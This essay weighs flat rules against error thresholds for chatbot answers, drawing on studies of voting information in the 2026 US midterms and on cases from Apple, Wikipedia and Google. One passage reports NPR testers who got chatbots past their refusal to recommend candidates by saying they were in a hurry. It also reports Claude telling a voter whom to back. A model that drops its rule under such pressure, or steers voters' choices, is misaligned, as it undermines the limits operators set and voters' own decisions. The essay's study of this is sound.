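Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. "Don't drive above 30 miles an hour" is a rule, and anyone with a speedometer can tell whether she is breaking it. "Don't drive dangerously" is a standard, which somebody has to interpret in each case. An editor could set a rule that the chatbot never states a voting deadline in its own words, or a standard that it states a deadline when it is reliable enough.

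In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer discusses a restaurant that bans dogs after one annoys the customers. The ban also keeps out well-behaved dogs, and does nothing about badly behaved people. Every rule gets some cases wrong in this way, because it picks them out by a simple feature rather than by the harm it is meant to prevent. Schauer defends rules on the grounds that people judging each case for themselves also make mistakes, and may make more than they would by following the rule.

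In an invented example, 1,000 voters ask about a deadline, and the official database is right for 990 of them and out of date for 10. Under a flat rule, the software always shows the database record, so it misleads 10 people. An operator might instead let the model override records it classifies as out of date. If the model identifies all 10 outdated records but also wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the good ones, it misleads about 20 people. The flat rule is better, even though everyone knows it gives some wrong answers.

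By the same arithmetic, the editor would be justified in lifting the rule if the model overrode fewer than about 1 per cent of the good records and caught nearly all the bad ones. By the earlier calculation, the editor could establish that the override rate is this low by testing about 300 good records and finding no wrong overrides.

Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, points out in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a rule's content is worked out before anyone acts on it, while a standard's content has to be worked out again in each case. Rules therefore save work in situations that come up often. If staff need 200 hours to connect a chatbot to an official database and five minutes to review one generated answer, the database takes less staff time after 2,400 questions. A village library that gets ten such questions a year should review the answers by hand.

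A practical ban is most likely to be worthwhile when a mistake would be serious and irreversible, when readers have no time to check, or when an exact answer is easy to look up. The ban is still a judgement of degree, though the editor makes it once for a whole class of questions. She should therefore write down, when she adopts the ban, what test result would end it.

### Voting information in the 2026 midterms

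American researchers gathered a great deal of evidence on voting questions before the elections of 3 November 2026. The biggest study, by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covers 151,872 answers about 63 contested races, given by ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode (Gardner, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). The team chose its questions using data from Google Autocomplete, which suggests common searches as people type, according to the nonprofit's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026).

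NPR reported the October results the day before the election, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's story. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9 per cent were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

The 13.9 per cent average combines very different error rates. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four, and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven products answered equal numbers of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7 per cent. An editor who rejected all chatbots because of the average would be treating them alike even though some make errors several times as often as others.

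In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Giving too late a deadline is the dangerous error, since a voter who is given too early a deadline merely registers early. But the harm depends on local law. Michigan lets people register in person through election day, so a misled voter there has another chance. Texas closes registration about 30 days before the election, and a voter who misses that date can't vote in it.

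#### A stricter count

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, found more problems in June. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), researchers asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. They compared each answer with a reference answer compiled from official sources.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English (per cent) |
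|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 |

Overall, 29 per cent of the English answers had a fault. Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, and a voter who relied on that date would have found the polling station closed. DeepSeek relied most on old information, describing past elections in a fifth of its English answers.

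Much of the gap between 29 and 13.9 per cent comes from what each team counted. Outdated and inaccurate answers made up 12 per cent of the English total, close to the other study's figure. Most of the rest, 16 per cent of all answers, were correct but incomplete or unclear. De la Fuente and colleagues describe only the 12 per cent as able to mislead voters meaningfully, yet their marking guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or being turned away. On that definition, an editor should count all 29 per cent as dangerous. The researchers also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the national rate is probably lower.

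Spanish speakers fared worse. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 to 55 per cent, and it fell for every model.

The models did much better against rumours. When the researchers asked leading questions about supposed fraud or tampered voting machines, every model usually refuted the false claim, and none affirmed such claims more than 4 per cent of the time. A ban on all election topics would therefore prevent the election tasks chatbots do badly, but it would also stop them from refuting rumours, which they do fairly well.

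#### What the companies object

Anthropic objected that the nonprofit had run part of its test through an API, the connection programmers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit told NPR that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. De la Fuente and colleagues used an API for five of their six models and concede that voters might see different answers. Meta made the same objection in 2024, when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* described a test in which most of the expert raters judged about half the answers inaccurate.

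It is a fair objection, and an editor can meet it easily enough by typing a few hundred questions into the product her readers use. The institute's researchers had to do that for Meta's chatbot, which offered no comparable API, and Meta's came out with the lowest English score. (They warn against comparing it directly with the others, because the procedure differed.)

Microsoft responded that it had improved Copilot's replies to election questions. If so, October's error rate may be out of date, which is a reason to test Copilot again before concluding that the problem is gone.

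The institute's report notes that its researchers asked each question only once, and that a model may answer differently the next time. The 900 English answers, one from each of the six models to each of 150 questions, still give a fair estimate of how often the models err across those questions. They are a weaker guide to which particular questions are safe, because a model that gave the right deadline in June might have given a wrong one on the next attempt.

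#### Why a flat rule suits voting logistics

Voting dates and places meet all the conditions for a practical ban. A missed vote cannot be recovered, a voter who asks the night before has little time to check, and officials already keep the answer in a database. If that database is wrong once in 500 times, a chatbot would have to cut its 5.9 per cent rate of misleading errors to about a thirtieth to match it. To prove that it had, the editor would need roughly 1,500 test answers with no misleading errors, and she would have to repeat the test after every update. Even if the chatbot passed, her readers would gain almost nothing over looking up the answer in the database.

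The case for the ban is weaker for questions whose answers can't simply be looked up. A student who moved between counties last month, and whose driving licence shows her parents' address, needs someone to apply several rules to her situation. A chatbot that explains those rules and gives her the election office's number may be better than a page of deadlines. An editor should set a strict error threshold for such questions.

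### Showing the official record

OpenAI has in effect adopted this rule for ChatGPT in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), details of registration, deadlines and polling places now come from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles them with state and local election officials. Live vote counts in the United States and Brazil come from the Associated Press, and OpenAI treats election officials as the authority on voting rules and certified results.

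In 2024 ChatGPT mostly referred people with voting questions to other sources. OpenAI counted about a million responses in the month before the election that directed users to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* describes an approach at Anthropic that sounds similar, in which Claude directs users to TurboVote, a tool for voters from the nonprofit Democracy Works. The newsletter's author sits on the Democracy Works board. Referrals help only the people who follow them, and few readers click on links, so putting the record in the answer reaches people whom a referral would miss.

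The lookup leaves out many small towns, because Democracy Works (2026) covers every election only in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. It also passes on emergency changes, such as a polling place moved on election day, so the chatbot can't rely on a copy it saved last week. If the model rewrites the record before displaying it, the omissions seen in the June test could return. An editor should ask a supplier whether readers see the record itself or the model's version of it.

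OpenAI announced on 20 October that the lookup service was live, about two weeks after registration had closed in Texas. The October study may have collected many of ChatGPT's answers before 20 October, so its figure of one in ten is weak evidence of how well the lookup works. Until someone repeats the test, there is little basis for assuming that the lookup has solved the problem.

Outside the United States, voters may have no such service. Anchor Change also reports that the British think tank Demos asked AI services about three Scottish constituencies and got misinformation in response to 34 per cent of its questions, including a false claim that voters needed identification. The newsletter's author suspects that the companies hadn't got round to preparing for Scotland. Where an AI service isn't connected to an official source, the flat rule should be to refuse to answer and give the election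 office's address.

### Advice on whom to vote for

In October 2025, a week before the Dutch general election, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned people against using chatbots to choose a party. *AP warns* (2025) reports that four chatbots named one of the same two parties as the best match in more than 56 per cent of cases. One chatbot did so more than 80 per cent of the time.

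According to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each of the 15 parties that had won seats in parliament at the previous election, and asked for advice. Because each party had the same number of profiles, the two favourites, Geert Wilders' Party for Freedom and the alliance of the Greens and Labour, should together have come first in about 13 per cent of cases. The chatbots almost never recommended some smaller parties, even to a voter whose views matched theirs exactly.

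The authority used two established websites for comparison, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which ask voters about 30 questions and show which parties agree with them most. Both use the parties' published positions and a method that outsiders can inspect. The authority stresses that these sites show where the parties stand in relation to the voter's own views and don't give voting advice.

The argument so far concerns accuracy and openness, and a better chatbot could overcome it. Researchers have already tried to build one. The German service Wahl.Chat answers from party manifestos, reports each party's statements without endorsing them, and tells users when a manifesto doesn't cover their question. But researchers at TU Dortmund University found that German AI voting aids contradicted themselves, and they want such tools to be certified before voters rely on them.

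Better evidence comes from the United States. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of elections. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign, people who used the guide chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than the comparison group did. They also rated the guide as unbiased, though a voter can't easily judge that from a single conversation.

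#### Informing a choice and making it

Even a voting guide that worked perfectly might not make it acceptable for a chatbot to tell people how to vote. When a newspaper endorses a candidate, it does so publicly and a publisher takes responsibility for it. Every reader sees the same endorsement, and the candidate it opposes can answer it. A chatbot's recommendation reaches one person in private, may differ from the one her neighbour gets, and represents nobody's considered view. If it leans slightly towards one party in millions of conversations, no opponent will ever see enough of them to object.

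A request for information can easily become a request for a decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter, a self-described liberal Democrat, who wanted to keep the Republican candidate for mayor, Spencer Pratt, out of the final round. She asked Claude for links to progressive groups and for strategic options. Claude gave her voter guides and descriptions of the races, which she could check, but it also advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced and Pratt lost, so in hindsight she could have chosen between the two Democrats on their merits. The advice may still have been reasonable at the time, but it relied on a forecast of how other people would vote, and she had no way to judge its accuracy.

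An editor can draw the line between comparing and recommending. "These two candidates support rent control and this one opposes it" is a factual claim readers can check, so it needs an error threshold and a source. "Vote for Bass" is a recommendation, so it needs a flat rule. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, draws much the same line in Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's article. Zhu would let chatbots explain unfamiliar terms, and found that participants without a university education were more likely to feel better informed after using one. But Zhu thinks users should ask about parties, not for recommendations.

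#### Whether the refusal holds

Most companies already tell their chatbots not to recommend candidates. NPR tested five chatbots on races in New York, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. All five refused at first. When the testers said they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative within two or three prompts. None gave the independent a list.

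OpenAI replied that the test deliberately tried to produce such answers and doesn't reflect how most people use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's two lists were framed as responses to criteria in the prompts, and that people asked whom or what to vote for in about one in 10,000 American Claude conversations during a week in September. Both points bear on how much harm the lists do, but neither addresses the criticism from Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, that a rule against recommendations "has to work every time".

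A ban that exists only as an instruction to the model works in practice as an error threshold that the operator did not choose, rather than as a flat rule. If a model refuses 95 per cent of requests for recommendations, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks three times has a 14 per cent chance of getting one. As with abstention, separate software can enforce the limit more dependably by checking each answer for recommendations before the reader sees it. That check will make mistakes too, but the operator can tune it to err towards blocking and measure how often it fails.

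### Rules that publishers and platforms already use

#### Apple's news summaries

In late 2024, Apple began summarizing groups of iPhone notifications in a single line. In December, users of the BBC's news app read in one of these summaries that Luigi Mangione, then charged with murdering an American health-insurance executive, had shot himself. He hadn't, and the BBC hadn't reported that he had. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to withdraw the feature, arguing that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice". In January 2025, another summary named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final.

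Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps that month. It brought them back as an option with iOS 26 in September 2025, with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning.

The temporary ban made sense because the false headline appeared under the BBC's name, so readers took it as the BBC's statement, and because people glance at notifications without opening them. The original headlines were also available for free. These are stronger reasons for the ban than random sampling, since greedy decoding could also have merged several headlines into a false one, and would then have sent the same falsehood to everyone with the same notifications.

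Apple's decision to bring the summaries back is harder to defend. Making them optional helps, because the people who see them have agreed to. But a general warning does little to help readers catch errors, and Apple published no error rate showing that the summaries had become good enough. Readers also can't consent on behalf of the publisher whose name appears beside a mistake. Apple could have asked journalists to compare a few thousand summaries with the original headlines, and lifted the suspension once the rate of misleading summaries fell below a limit set in advance.

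#### Wikipedia's limits on generated articles

The volunteers who run the English-language Wikipedia have tightened their rules on language models in stages. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete an article without the usual discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had reviewed a model's output, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. In November they adopted a guideline against using language models to write articles from scratch. In March 2026 they prohibited using a model to generate or rewrite article text, with conditional exceptions for basic copy-editing of an editor's own prose and for translation.

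Their stated reason is that such text often breaks the site's core policies, which require that readers be able to check claims against published sources. A person could reject many human drafts for the same reason. Generated text differs in how much work it takes to check compared with producing it, as Kaplow's analysis would suggest. A contributor can generate a faulty article in a minute, while a volunteer may need an hour to find out whether its references support it. At those rates, volunteers would soon be unable to judge each article on its merits.

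The prohibition fails in the way Schauer describes. It excludes a careful, fully checked article if a model wrote the first draft, but allows a careless one that a person wrote. Volunteers also can't see how someone produced a text, so for fast deletion they look for visible signs of carelessness. A contributor who removes those signs may escape notice.

A controlled trial could show whether the ban is still worth keeping. Experienced volunteers would check generated and human drafts without knowing which was which, and record the errors and the time spent. If the generated drafts needed no more work than the human ones and left no more errors, the stated reason would no longer support the ban.

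#### Google's restraint on politics

Xu and colleagues found that Google shows AI Overviews less often on politically sensitive topics than on others. Google says it shows them where they add something to ordinary results and where it has high confidence in their quality, and holds them back on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing subjects. It doesn't publish the criteria or a list of the topics.

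Queries phrased as questions also produced overviews far more often than other queries, which did so 9.5 per cent of the time. Anyone trying to work out Google's policy from outside therefore has to compare political questions with other questions, and names with other names.

Users can't rely on a policy they can't see. The news site CyberScoop reports that in February 2026, between two rounds of a study of voters' questions, Google AI suddenly began answering election questions with only links when people asked in private browsing mode. A rule's main advantage over a standard is that people know in advance what it forbids, and Google gives up that advantage by not disclosing the boundaries.

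The choice of subject is also questionable if the aim is to prevent harm. Google returned an overview for nearly all the health questions in the September audit, including ones about possible emergencies. A wrong answer about a head injury can kill a child, which is far more serious than annoying many people with a wrong answer about a candidate's record. Google may have good evidence that its health answers are more reliable, but little in the audit suggests that they are.

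Withholding overviews on politics in general may also deprive readers of useful information. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an experiment in which people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web. Ordinary search results can also be wrong. In October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. Its figures had appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races, but also in major poll aggregators, including the *New York Times*'s, so readers who avoided AI could have seen the same false numbers.

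### Eight tasks compared

The rates for medicine and opening hours below come from the earlier invented examples. An editor would replace them with her own.

| Task | Flat rule or threshold | Ground | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct quotations | Flat rule: print only words that match the source | A quotation has to be the speaker's exact words | Nothing; an exact-match check lets a chatbot comply |
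| Certified election results | Flat rule: copy the official figures and name the official | Only an official can certify | Nothing, however accurate the model |
| Voting dates and places | Flat rule: show the official record | A lost vote is irreversible and a lookup is cheap | Tests showing fewer errors than the database makes |
| Whether an unusual case qualifies to vote | Strict threshold, with the election office's number | No single record holds the answer | Misleading errors above the limit, or an official service that answers such cases |
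| Whom to vote for | Flat rule against recommendations; threshold for comparing positions | The choice belongs to the voter | For recommendations, nothing; for comparisons, signs of a lean towards some parties |
| A child's medicine dose | Flat rule: show the leaflet's dosing table | Errors are grave and parents miss most of them | An error rate below 1 in 300, or readers who have no access to a leaflet |
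| Summaries of news alerts | Flat rule until tested: show the original headline | Readers only glance, and the publisher's name is on the alert | A published test below a limit fixed in advance, and the publisher's consent |
| Library opening hours | Threshold of 4 per cent, or 12 if time saved counts | A mistake costs half an hour | A live feed from the library, which would make an exact lookup cheap |
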